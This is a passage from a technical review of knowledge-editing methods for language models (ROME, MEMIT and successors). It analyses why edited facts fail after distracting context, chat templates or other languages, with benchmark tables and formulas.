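A related passage can weaken an edit by moving the key, since the last token of the name attends to earlier statements about the same subject. It can also make the old answer more likely without changing the key much. For example, a biography that never says "basketball" can still mention the Chicago Bulls. Ma and colleagues report that, with related context, the old answer returned in 26.3% of cases after a ROME edit and 14.5% after a MEMIT edit. These rates don't show how much each cause contributed, because either one can bring back the old answer.

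Another version of the test replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun. ROME's accuracy after the related passage was then 21.3% and MEMIT's was 39.6%. The question no longer contains a subject token where the edit could act, so the new answer has to come from the places where the passage mentions the subject. A better match between the test key and the stored key could help only at those mentions.

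Key drift cannot explain every failure. IKE, an editing method that supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, stores no key, but its score still fell from 99.7% to 93.2% after the related passage. This drop is small compared with ROME's.

### CHED and the pull of the old answer

Park and colleagues built CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to test edits when the prompt follows a short text that is likely to distract the model. It extends 21,782 facts from CounterFact. For each fact, they collected "hop words", entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old object or the new object. They preferred rare words close in meaning to the subject or object they were linked to, assuming that a common word like "English" gives the model little information. GPT-4o mini then used each hop word in a sentence of at most 20 words that didn't name the subject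 or either object.

For the edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one such word is "FIBA", the international basketball federation. Other sentences name the subject, the old object or the new object outright. Park and colleagues applied 1,000 edits and let the model continue the prompt for up to 50 tokens. An edit succeeds only if the continuation contains the new object and not the old one.

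| Text before the editing prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | Mistral-7B-Instruct, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 86.5% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 80.1% |
| Names the old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Names the new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 84.0% |
| Word related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Word related to the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 71.0% |
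| Word related to the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 81.6% |

A single preceding sentence that names the old object halves MEMIT's success in Llama-3, while one that names the new object slightly raises it. All these sentences are short, so the number of tokens before the name can't explain the difference. Even the unedited model gives the new, false answer in 40.1% of cases just because the preceding sentence mentions it. A sentence about the old object can therefore presumably work against an edit without changing the key.

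The scoring exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it counts an edit as a failure if the continuation mentions the old object, even when the model also states the new one. A model that has just read about basketball may mention it again even if it has said that Jordan plays soccer. Such failures also occur without a distracting sentence. In one continuation, an edited model stated that Jalil Lespert's mother tongue was Dutch, as the edit required, but the edit counted as a failure because the model added that Lespert had a good understanding of French, the old object.

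In an ablation with Llama-3, Park and colleagues looked only at the first 10 tokens of the continuation. By this measure, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after sentences related to the old object, compared with 72.7% in the main test. Success rose to 88.2% when they replaced the hop word with a random word, and to 92.4% when they used random sentences. Random text therefore lowers success by at most 8 points here, since success without preceding text can't exceed 100%.

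Park and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the hop words. The 10-token scores support this only weakly, since swapping the word recovers 1.7 of the 5.9 points between related and random sentences. The word matters much more when the sentence comes from the user in a chat. Another of their comparisons, with the same 90.9% baseline as the main test, also suggests a much larger effect. Putting the hop word alone before the prompt reduced success to 73.2%, almost exactly as much as the full sentence did. A word like "FIBA" may mainly make the old object more likely to appear later in the continuation, which the 10-token measure misses.

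The type of word also mattered. When Park and colleagues built the sentences from common words linked to the old object, success was 88.0%, against 72.7% with rare ones. Both sets of sentences push the subject to a similar position in the text, so if key drift causes the 15-point difference, the drift must depend on the meaning of the preceding words, which a model's attention allows.

### How an edit can fail although its key matches

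The attention heads that carry the new answer from the subject to the end of the prompt can also attend to the distracting text. In Park and colleagues' example, an edit changes Tim Cook's company from Apple to Amazon, and a question about the iPhone precedes the prompt. The last token attends more to "iPhone" than to any other word in that question. Over the later layers, the prediction decoded from the residual stream shifts toward "Apple".

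In the logit example, one can write the pull of the distracting text as an amount $d$ in favor of the old answer:

$$\text{new answer's lead} = 6.9f - 2.3 - d$$

With a perfectly matched key, the edit fails only if $d$ exceeds 4.6, but with $f = 0.6$, a pull of 1.84 is enough. A text can therefore make an edit fail by combining a moderate shift in the key with a moderate pull toward the old answer, even if neither would be enough alone.

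The attention weights in each head also sum to 1, so any weight the last token puts on the preceding text leaves less for the subject and the other tokens. Even 512 unrelated tokens could weaken an edit this way, so the drift that Yan and colleagues measured may not account for all of the 10 points that ROME lost in LLaMA-2.

To see which words attract attention, Park and colleagues averaged the last token's attention over all layers and heads. In unedited Llama-3, a word related to the old object received more attention than any other word in the preceding text in 61.8% of cases, compared with 40.6% for random words and about 21% expected by chance. After MEMIT edits, the figure for words related to the old object was still 59.1%. Words related to the new object received the most attention even more often (67.1% before editing) but did far less harm, so the harm depends on which answer a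 word favors. High attention also doesn't prove influence, because a head can attend to a token and copy little from it.

There is some evidence that the share of the edit varies on CHED too. Park and colleagues compared the hidden states at the subject's last token after 15 CHED sentences, before and after editing with MEMIT. The states were further apart after the edits, especially in later layers. A single edit in a single layer adds the same vector in two contexts if their shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equal, so it can change the distance between their hidden states at that layer only if the shares differ. The larger spread therefore suggests that the share varies between sentences. It does not measure $f$, however, because the model contained 1,000 edits at once, and higher layers can magnify differences that were small at the edited ones.

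### An experiment that would separate the two causes

One could restore the full edit at test time while leaving the distracting text in place. For ROME, this means running the edited model on a CHED prompt, computing $f$ at the subject's last token, and adding the missing part of the correction, $(1-f)(v^* - Wk^*)$, to the edited layer's output. If the model then gives the new answer, the failure depended on the weakened edit; if it still gives the old one, the text is enough to cause the failure even with the full edit.

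Replacing the test key with the stored key $k^*$ is simpler than adding only the missing correction, and it also gives $f = 1$. But it removes the part of $W$'s output that came from the context, which adding only the correction preserves. With MEMIT, one would have to add the correction at every edited layer, starting from the lowest. The correction would have to restore the share that the edit has on its own prompt, which is already below 1.

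The reverse experiment reproduces the drift's effect without the distracting sentence. The model sees the plain editing prompt, but the edited layer adds only the share $f$ of the edit that it delivered after that sentence. If the model still prefers the new answer, the loss of edit strength was too small to cause the failure by itself. Another version keeps the distracting sentence but blocks attention from the last token to it, which doesn't change the subject's key.

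Both experiments should include random text and text that names the old object. If the distraction explanation is right, restoring the full edit will help little after a sentence that names the old object. After random text, it should help only to the extent that the key had drifted, and any remaining loss would suggest diluted attention. An easier first step is to record $f$ for every CHED prompt and compare prompts with similar values. If the edit still fails more often after sentences about the old object than after random ones, the difference comes from something other than the strength of the edit.

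## Chat templates, instructions and other domains

People mostly use edited models through chat software, which wraps every message in a template. ROME and MEMIT compute the stored key from plain text, so the template puts the subject's name in a new context. Several studies have found that edits work less often with a template, but there is almost no direct evidence of how much the template changes the key.

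### What comes before the name in a chat

A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. In the Qwen template that Liu and colleagues used, each turn starts with a special token and the name of a role (system, user or assistant), and ends with another special token. The system turn holds general instructions. At the end, the template opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

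One edit changes the model's location for Imo State from Nigeria to Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. The table shows the editing prompt and a templated question about the same fact, each split at the subject's name. Bold marks the token where ROME and MEMIT read the key.

| | Editing prompt | Templated question |
|---|---|---|
| Before the name | Nothing | Token that opens the system turn, and its role name; a request to answer from the model's own knowledge; token that closes the turn; token that opens the user's turn, and its role name; a request for an exact answer; "Question: Where is" |
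| Name | Imo **State** | Imo **State** |
| After the name | "is located in" | "located?"; token that closes the user's turn; token that opens the assistant's turn, and its role name |

Only the text before the name can affect the key. In the templated question, that text is roughly forty tokens long, about four times the length of ROME's longest default prefix.

Templates also differ between model families. In the versions Park and colleagues wrote out, Llama-3 has role names and several special tokens, while Mistral only puts a pair of instruction markers around the user's message. Neither version includes system text. The same question therefore gives the subject a different context in each model.

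ROME's and MEMIT's prefixes contain no chat template because the model generates them by continuing ordinary words such as "The" or "Because". A special token could appear in such a continuation only by chance, and a complete system turn doesn't fit into ten tokens. The Wikipedia articles used to compute the preservation covariance have no templates either. This causes a bias in the estimated key that more prefixes of the same kind can't remove. The bias is probably quite consistent within one application, where every question follows the same system text.

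### Keys for statements, questions and instructions

The comparison by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. It used three forms of the same fact: the statement used for the edit, a natural question, and a question with an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same subject's keys had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 across these forms, against about 0.04 between different subjects.

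Liu and colleagues conclude that the key changes minimally, but a cosine of 0.9 allows a fairly large change. If two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity $c$, the drift between them is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length, which is 0.40 times for $c = 0.92$ and 0.49 times for $c = 0.88$. Cosines alone don't measure how much of the edit this drift removes.

It is also doubtful that these figures include the template. Liu and colleagues illustrate the measurement with a plain-text instruction to answer without explanation, followed by the question of who runs Apple, with no role names or special tokens. If the measured keys came from texts like this one, the similarities describe the effect of instructions, and the full template could move the key further.

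### Why the scores on instructions are low

For the accuracy tests, Liu and colleagues did use the full template. They had a language model rewrite statements from S2RKE as questions and put the questions into instruction templates, which gave 2,000 test queries. They also built LoCoMo-Edit, a harder test based on seven long conversations. They extracted statements about the speakers, edited 5 to 10 of them into the model at a time, and asked 893 questions. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

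| Method | S2RKE efficacy, Qwen2.5-7B | S2RKE efficacy, Llama-3.1-8B | LoCoMo-Edit F1, Qwen2.5-7B | LoCoMo-Edit F1, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0 | 22.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 | 15.9 | 14.4 |

AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that keeps the weight change out of directions common in ordinary text. The unedited Qwen model scores 26.0 on S2RKE, so MEMIT's edits add only about 24 points.

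Much of MEMIT's shortfall has nothing to do with the template. S2RKE changes several facts about one subject together, and Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, showed that MEMIT handles this badly even in plain text. The facts share a key, but each needs its own value. Suppose $n$ facts have exactly the same stored key and need the corrections $r_1, \dots, r_n$. For one layer, MEMIT's formula then gives

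$$\Delta k^* = \frac{nq}{\lambda + nq}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The layer adds at most the average of the corrections. Liu and colleagues edited four facts about Imo State (its location, capital, longitude and latitude), so the layer would add each correction at no more than a quarter of its strength, mixed with the other three, even if the test key matched the estimated key perfectly.

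Dong and colleagues tested the conflict with 100 invented facts about the same person, John Smith. MEMIT's success rate fell sharply with only two facts in a batch and dropped below 50% with ten. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 31% with all 100 facts, compared with 99% when every fact had a different subject. The loss was smaller when the keys in a batch were further apart. Key drift may therefore help MEMIT here. If "The capital of Imo State is" gives a somewhat different key from "Imo State is located in", MEMIT can partly separate the two facts.

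MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by using a single value per subject, so its results better show how much the instruction format lowers efficacy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its efficacy on S2RKE fell from 99.2 with the original statements to 75.5 with instructions. But the format combines a new wording of the fact, the instruction and the template, and all three could contribute to the drop.

Wording seems to matter a lot, judging by the paraphrase scores. MEMIT-Merge scored 55.6 on reworded statements and 52.8 on reworded instructions, so once the wording had changed, the instruction format lowered the score by only about three more points.

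The Imo State example also shows that a chat can give an edit more than one chance to work. Asked where Imo State is, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge replied that it "is located in Poland". The reply repeated the editing prompt almost word for word, so the name passed through the edited layers again, but the model still didn't produce the new answer. It didn't give the old answer, Nigeria, either, which would have been more likely if the edit were missing. The model may have been mixing the edits, since the edited latitude and longitude, 48 and 17, describe a place near Bratislava, not far from southern Poland.

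The results on LoCoMo-Edit are harder to interpret. MEMIT gained only 2.5 points in Qwen and 1.0 in Llama over the unedited models, and AlphaEdit made Qwen worse. But the questions are about dates and combinations of facts, and the subjects are people known only by common first names such as Caroline. When asked where Caroline had moved from, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge replied that the question contained no specific information. A model could fail on such questions for many reasons even if the subject's key matched.

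### The same sentence as plain text and as a user's message

Park and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using their CHED sentences. They put each sentence before the editing prompt, either as plain text or as the user's message. In the chat version, the editing prompt, including the subject's name, became the start of the assistant's reply. As in their ablation, they evaluated only the first ten tokens of the continuation.

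| Method | Word related to old object, plain text | Same, user's message | Random text, plain text | Same, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| PMET | 66.0% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| JEEP | 62.6% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| EMMET | 93.1% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

PMET and JEEP are successors of MEMIT, and EMMET is a batch method with ROME's hard constraint. These edits changed facts about many different subjects, so the value conflicts in S2RKE do not apply here.

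Random text doesn't favor the old answer, so MEMIT's loss of 5 points there is the best available estimate of the template's own effect. In two other sets of random sentences, the losses were 5.4 and 3.7 points. With related words, the loss was 12.6 points, so more than half of it depends on the topic of the user's message. When Park and colleagues kept the related sentences but replaced the related word with a random one, the loss from the chat format was only 3 points.

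The template could still move the key by the same amount in all these cases, since a small loss of strength matters more when a distracting word already makes the old answer more likely. We therefore can't tell from these percentages how much of the 12.6 points comes from the key.

Park and colleagues suggest that models attend more to the user's words because they are trained to serve users. The attention weights partly support this. After MEMIT edits, a word related to the old object received the most attention in 59.1% of cases in plain text and 69.7% in the chat format. For random words, the share rose more, from 44.7% to 60.8%, but these words did little harm. The chat format seems to increase attention to the user's message in general.

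EMMET's stability is not encouraging, because edits that act on almost any key will also survive a change of format. After 1,000 edits, its specificity was 14.7, compared with 48.1 for the unedited model, and the model's average score on general tasks had fallen from 49.9 to 7.4.

This comparison includes no measurements of keys and no condition that uses the template without a preceding sentence. One could fill both gaps by recording $f$ at the subject's last token while adding the parts of the template one at a time: the opening tokens, the system text, the instruction and the question. This needs only ordinary runs of the model, because $f$ depends on the keys and the covariance, not on the new value.

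Editing in the chat format can greatly improve methods other than ROME and MEMIT. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compares editing with and without the chat template, scoring outputs by their overlap with the reference answer. The template raised the score from 43.2% to 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 56.3% to 70.6% for AdaLoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. The paper suggests mismatched internal representations as a likely cause of the difference but does not measure them. Neither method stores a subject key, so these results are little evidence of how much ROME or MEMIT would gain.

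### Other languages

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues measured $f$ directly across languages in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, where they call it $\alpha$. They made ROME edits in English at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and computed the key for the same subject in four other languages, using a covariance from English Wikipedia.

| Language | Share of the edit, $f$ | Efficacy on CounterFact | $f$ after alignment | Efficacy after alignment |
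|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 72.6% | 0.858 | 61.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 33.6% | 0.579 | 39.5% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 49.6% | 0.618 | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 46.7% | 0.517 | 59.2% |

(The last two columns belong to an experiment described below.) Only about a fifth of an English edit reaches the German key, and almost nothing reaches the Hindi or Urdu key. The German share was higher in earlier layers, peaking at about 0.4 near layer 12, but the Hindi and Urdu shares stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

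The efficacy scores don't follow $f$. English reached only 50.8%, less than German, although $f$ is 1 for English by definition. ROME evidently worked poorly at this layer. In Hindi, the average edit changed the new answer's lead over the old one by −0.02 in log-probability, so the efficacy score of 49.6% probably reflects what the unedited model already preferred.

Verma and colleagues attribute the low shares to differences in grammar. English and Chinese put the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu put the verb last. Differences in script seem at least as important. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and share much of their everyday vocabulary, but they use different scripts, and ROME edits barely carried over between them. On CounterFact, an edit made in Hindi raised the new answer's lead by 0.73 in Hindi and 0.07 in Urdu. An edit made in German raised it by 1.30 in German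 and 0.88 in English, where most names are spelled as they are in German.

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, found a similar effect within a single script. They used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts in English or Catalan into a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them in the other language. Edits carried over less well if at most half of the subject's tokens were the same in the two languages. Even with identical tokens, the new answer's margin shrank noticeably, though success rates fell less. This evidence covers only accuracy, but it is what we would expect if the last token of the name largely determines the key and the words before it shift the key less.

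A better key match would not be enough to make edits work across languages. Let $r_1$ be the correction from the English edit and $r_2$ the correction that an edit made directly in the other language would produce. The English edit delivers $f r_1$, so it misses $r_2$ by

$$r_2 - f r_1 = (\gamma - f)\,r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$$

where $\gamma r_1$ is the part of $r_2$ along $r_1$, and $r_2^{\perp}$ is at right angles to it. For German, $\gamma$ averaged 0.47 and $r_2^{\perp}$ was 0.91 times as long as $r_1$. With these averages, adjusting $f$ to its best value would remove only about 7% of the squared error, and 4 to 5% in the other languages.

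This probably exaggerates the problem with values. The search for $v^*$ returns one of many vectors that would make the model give the new answer, so another solution can point in a different direction and still work. In a test with 21 facts, even an English paraphrase had a perpendicular component 0.72 times as long as $r_1$, compared with 0.83 for German and 0.92 to 1.03 for the other languages. The size of the miss was also only weakly correlated with the loss of editing success (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22).

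In the alignment experiment, Verma and colleagues tested the effect of better keys more directly. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 so that the same subject had similar internal states in different languages, and then made new edits. The share $f$ rose to between 0.52 and 0.86, but efficacy improved clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, stayed about the same in Hindi, and fell by 11 points in German. The fine-tuning changed more than the keys, since it also lowered the model's score on a language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points. Still, if poor key match had been the main obstacle, such a large increase in $f$ should have helped more.

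MEMIT also has a problem across languages, because a key that no longer identifies its subject can pick up shares of other edits from the same batch. Verma and colleagues found that the ratio of the total size of these unwanted shares to that of the intended ones was between 4 and 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu. With 50 edits in a batch, each subject has 49 unwanted shares, so dividing by $\sqrt{49} = 7$ gives the typical size of one. In Hindi and Urdu, a typical unrelated edit therefore had 1.1 to 2.9 times the influence of the subject's own edit. However, MEMIT performed badly in this setup even in English, with an efficacy of about 5% on CounterFact in Llama.

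*CLM-Bench* (2026) compares the weight changes from edits in different languages and, according to Verma and colleagues' summary, finds them nearly orthogonal. The difference could come from the keys, the values or both. For two ROME edits, the cosine between the weight changes is the cosine between the two corrections multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors $C^{-1}k^*$, so it is close to zero if either factor is.

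### Code, dialogue and specialist text

No published work appears to measure subject keys in program code, long dialogues, or specialist text such as medical records and legal documents. LoCoMo-Edit takes its facts from conversations, but its test questions omit those conversations, so it doesn't show how a long dialogue affects a key.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), a study of a newer editing method, is related to this question only in its terminology. It trains an "address" for each edit that determines which internal states trigger the edit. The training procedure transferred to other model families almost without loss, but the study did not test transfer to other domains, and all three of its benchmarks are in English. An ALOE address also represents the whole request, including the relation, while a subject key represents a name in its context.

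Li and colleagues first trained the addresses on prepared prompts and then refined them on states recorded while the model was generating text. Without the refinement, efficacy was 55 points lower. A model's internal states while it generates text apparently differ enough from its states on prepared prompts to affect efficacy. Subject keys could have the same problem in dialogue whenever a model names the subject in its own reply, but nobody has tested this for ROME or MEMIT.

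Drift may be large in code, because a program may write the Space Needle as "space_needle" or "SpaceNeedle", which can split into different tokens from the ordinary name. The key would then come from a different last token, as it often does with rephrased names, where $f$ in LLaMA-2 7B generally fell below 0.4. A medical or legal document usually keeps the name's spelling, so drift would have to come from the preceding text and may be no larger than after other long passages.

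## Methods that widen, align or replace the stored key

To fix a poor match between the test key and the stored key, researchers have tried computing the stored key from a wider range of texts, moving the test key toward the stored key, weighting the match differently, writing the edit into more layers, and training a separate trigger. Most of these methods also change the value, so higher accuracy doesn't by itself mean that the keys match better. r-ROME and C-ROME are a different kind of repair, since they only make ROME's code use the averaged key consistently.

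### Prefixes built from the fact itself

CoRE, by Park and colleagues, keeps MEMIT's weight update but gives each edit 15 prefix sentences that name the subject, the old object or the new object. MEMIT computes both the key and the value from the prefixed prompts, so the new prefixes change both.

CoRE also adds a penalty to the search for the value:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{MEMIT}}(v) + \frac{\mu}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

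Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after prefix $i$, $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, $D$ is the size of a hidden state and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With 15 prefixes, the inner sum has 105 pairs. In Llama-3, CoRE edits layer 3 and applies the penalty to all 28 layers above it.

The penalty can favor values that the higher layers process similarly in different contexts, but it can't improve the stored key, because a key at layer 3 doesn't depend on anything in higher layers. It also can't train the edit to work with a weak key match, because the value search applies the whole edit to every prefix.

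| Model and text before the editing prompt | MEMIT | CoRE's prefixes only | Prefixes and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3, word related to the old object | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3, names the old object | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Mistral, none | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral, word related to the old object | 71.0% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Mistral, names the old object | 50.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |

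For words related to the old object, the prefixes account for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained in Llama-3 but only 3.2 of 8.8 in Mistral. The value accounts for at least the rest of each gain. The prefixes' share could come from the key, the value or both, since Park and colleagues always changed them together. Using CoRE's prefixes for the key alone, and then for the value alone, would show which.

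CoRE's specificity in Llama-3 is 34.8, about the same as MEMIT's 34.7. Its edits also hold up better in chats, even though its prefixes are plain sentences. When the user's message contains a word related to the old object, CoRE succeeds 84.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT.

CoRE's advantage is smaller in other tests. In GPT-J, CoRE reaches 76.7% with related words, compared with 69.3% for MEMIT, but PMET reaches 76.6% and EMMET 79.2% without CoRE's prefixes. On zsRE, CoRE raises efficacy only from 48.7% to 50.0% in Llama-3 and lowers it from 55.0% to 53.1% in GPT-J.

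Park and colleagues also found that hidden states at the subject's last token vary less between contexts after an edit with the penalty. This is weak evidence of better key matching, because a shorter correction could have the same effect. If two contexts receive shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of an edit, the edit moves their states apart by $(f_1 - f_2)(v^* - Wk^*)$, so shortening the correction $v^* - Wk^*$ reduces the gap even when both shares stay the same. A stronger penalty tended to lower success without preceding text and better preserve the model's general abilities, as expected if it shortened the correction.

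Attention explains little of CoRE's gain in plain text. A word related to the old object receives the most attention of any preceding word in 57.8% of cases after CoRE edits and 59.1% after MEMIT edits. The difference is larger in chats, where the figures are 65.9% for CoRE and 69.7% for MEMIT.

### An adapter that moves test keys

Yan and colleagues leave the stored key alone and change the test keys. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) inserts a small trained network, an adapter, just before the edited down-projection. It replaces each key $k$ with

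$$\hat{k} = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

where $p$ proposes a shift and the gate $g$ decides whether to apply it. The gate works token by token, and in use it leaves a key unchanged unless its output passes a threshold of 0.9.

The adapter learns from keys $k_s$ that the model computes for rephrased versions of the subject and for the subject in other contexts. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left|\frac{\hat{k}_s^{\,T}C^{-1}k^*}{\|\hat{k}_s\|}\right| + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(\hat{k}^*, k^*)$$

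The first term of the loss rewards whitened similarity to the stored key. Yan and colleagues divide by the length of $\hat{k}_s$ because the adapter otherwise lowered the loss just by making keys longer. The second term, a mean squared error, keeps the adapter from moving the stored key. Training takes ten steps per adapter and does not use the new answer.

For each fact, Yan and colleagues trained on half of the rephrased names, shuffled names and long texts, and kept the other half for testing. With ROME in LLaMA-2 7B, the success rates on CounterFact were:

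| Change to the prompt | Seen, ROME | Seen, with REP | Unseen, ROME | Unseen, with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name rephrased | 61.0% | 88.0% | 62.6% | 75.5% |
| Name shuffled | 13.0% | 59.9% | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| Long text before the prompt | 89.8% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 91.3% |

REP gains 27 points on rephrasings it has seen and 13 on new ones. A key with 11,008 entries can move in many directions, and five rephrasings cover few of them. A new rephrasing may also end in a token that none of the others had. The gate may then stay closed, or open and apply a shift that doesn't suit the new key. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the gate opened, so we can't tell which failure is more common.

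Making an edit trigger on a wider range of keys would probably make it trigger for other subjects too. In Qwen2 7B, REP with EMMET raised success on unseen rephrasings from 70.5% to 89.2%, nearly as high as on seen ones (92.9%), but specificity fell from 92.5% to 76.4%. Success on unseen shuffled names also rose, from 30.0% to 87.1%, and an edit that triggers on such names is unlikely to be selective. With ROME, specificity fell by 1.5 points in LLaMA-2 and 4.6 in Qwen2.

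The loss function may also push keys too far. Because it divides by the length of $\hat{k}_s$, the loss is lowest when the key points along $C^{-1}k^*$ rather than $k^*$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a key of length 1 parallel to $k^* = (1, 0.1)$ gets almost exactly the full edit. A key of the same length parallel to $C^{-1}k^* = (1, 10)$ gets about five times the edit and has a lower loss. The absolute value is another risk, because a strongly negative similarity lowers the loss as much as a positive one but reverses the edit. REP's gains could therefore come partly from edits that are stronger than intended. Measuring $f$ after the adapter would show whether this happens.

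REP gains little on long text, even on the half of those texts that its adapter trained on. On that half, it recovers only 1.9 of the 10.2 points that ROME loses relative to the original prompt, compared with 27 of 39 on seen rephrasings. If the adapter aligned both kinds of key equally well, most of the loss on long text would have to come from something other than the key. But the gate may also have left many of the long-text keys unchanged, because they had drifted less.

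REP also barely helps when the whole sentence is reworded. It raises ROME's success only from 63.8% to 66.9%, perhaps because much of the loss on such prompts comes from the words after the name.

The adapter is also large for a single fact. Its gate has an inner layer a tenth as wide as the key, so in LLaMA-2 an ordinary two-layer gate would have about 12 million weights, compared with 45 million in the edited matrix. Yan and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. A model with a thousand edits would need either a thousand adapters or one adapter that can tell a thousand subjects apart.

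### A different weighting and more prompt forms

RoSE, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the Wikipedia covariance with the identity matrix. In their measurements, this reduced the deviation between prompt forms. RoSE also changes the search for the value. For each fact, it fills eight hand-written templates with different forms of the prompt, averages their gradients, and combines the averages across all the facts about the subject.

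If the second step simply adds the averages, the extra prompt forms are a more likely cause of the benefit than this two-level structure, which Liu and colleagues credit with much of it. Every fact has the same number of templates, so adding the averages gives the same result as minimizing the average loss over all the prompts at once. Two templates raised the tolerance radius in Qwen2.5-7B above 27, compared with 23.3 for MEMIT-Merge, and using up to ten made little further difference.

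The table gives efficacy on S2RKE's instruction-style queries and specificity on unrelated facts.

| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT-Merge | Efficacy, RoSE | Specificity, MEMIT-Merge | Specificity, RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.4 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 |

A model edited with RoSE answers Merthyr Tydfil County in Wales when asked where Imo State is, whereas the one edited with MEMIT-Merge places it in Poland. On LoCoMo-Edit, the F1 score rises from 15.9 to 21.9 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.4 to 24.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are large relative gains, but most answers are still wrong.

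In the ablation, removing either the identity matrix or the extra templates lowered efficacy and the paraphrase score. Both reduced versions still did better than MEMIT-Merge, so each component helps without the other.

The templates help even when the covariance is still in place, which suggests that part of the original failure came from the value. A value that works in eight forms of the prompt is more likely to work in a ninth, even if the key match doesn't improve. But RoSE's pseudocode collects the subject's keys "across prompts", which may mean that keys from questions and instructions also enter the weight update. If so, the templates also widen the stored keys, and removing the templates tests two changes at once.

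The gain also depends on the kind of test prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the paraphrase score rises by 11 points for reworded instructions (from 52.8 to 63.8) but by only 5 for reworded statements (from 55.6 to 60.6). Liu and colleagues kept the test queries out of the editing process, but the templates probably include similar question and instruction forms. As with REP's unseen rephrasings, this likely makes the test easier than one that uses new kinds of prompts.

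RoSE takes slightly less time and memory than MEMIT-Merge, because it doesn't have to load the covariance. A batch of four edits takes 13.1 seconds instead of 15.0. But RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject together, which is awkward when the facts arrive over months.

### The same fact in several layers

He et al. proposed redundant editing for questions that combine two facts, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. The model has to identify the building before it can use the fact about its location, so it needs that fact in a later layer. An edit to a single early layer can take effect too early to help.

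Redundant editing runs ROME separately at each chosen layer of the original GPT-J and then puts all the edited matrices into one model. The two-hop columns give accuracy when the edit changes the first or the second fact.

| Edited layers | Two-hop, first fact | Two-hop, second fact | Mean | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 60.8 | 515.4 |
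| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 16.8 | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0 | 289.8 |

Lower fluency means more repetitive text. With six layers, mean two-hop accuracy nearly doubles, but the whole improvement comes from edits to the second fact. This fits the explanation that layer order matters and provides little evidence about keys.

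The six-layer model may also answer some two-hop questions correctly without combining any facts. When an edit changes the second fact, the correct answer to the two-hop question is the edit's new object. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, for instance, the answer to the question about the tallest building becomes Spain, and a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will often be right. The six-layer model evidently does output new objects too readily, since a specificity of 17.0 means that it gives the new object a higher probability than the correct one for 83% of neighboring subjects.

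Edits to the first fact provide a check, because the correct answer to those questions is not the new object. Accuracy on them fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. He et al. found that the new object had displaced the correct answer in 55.8% of the cases that the six-layer model would otherwise have got right. The figure was 29.8% with an edit at layer 5 alone and 3.2% in the unedited model. To see how much of the second-fact gain is real, one could ask two-hop questions about other subjects and count how often the new object appears.

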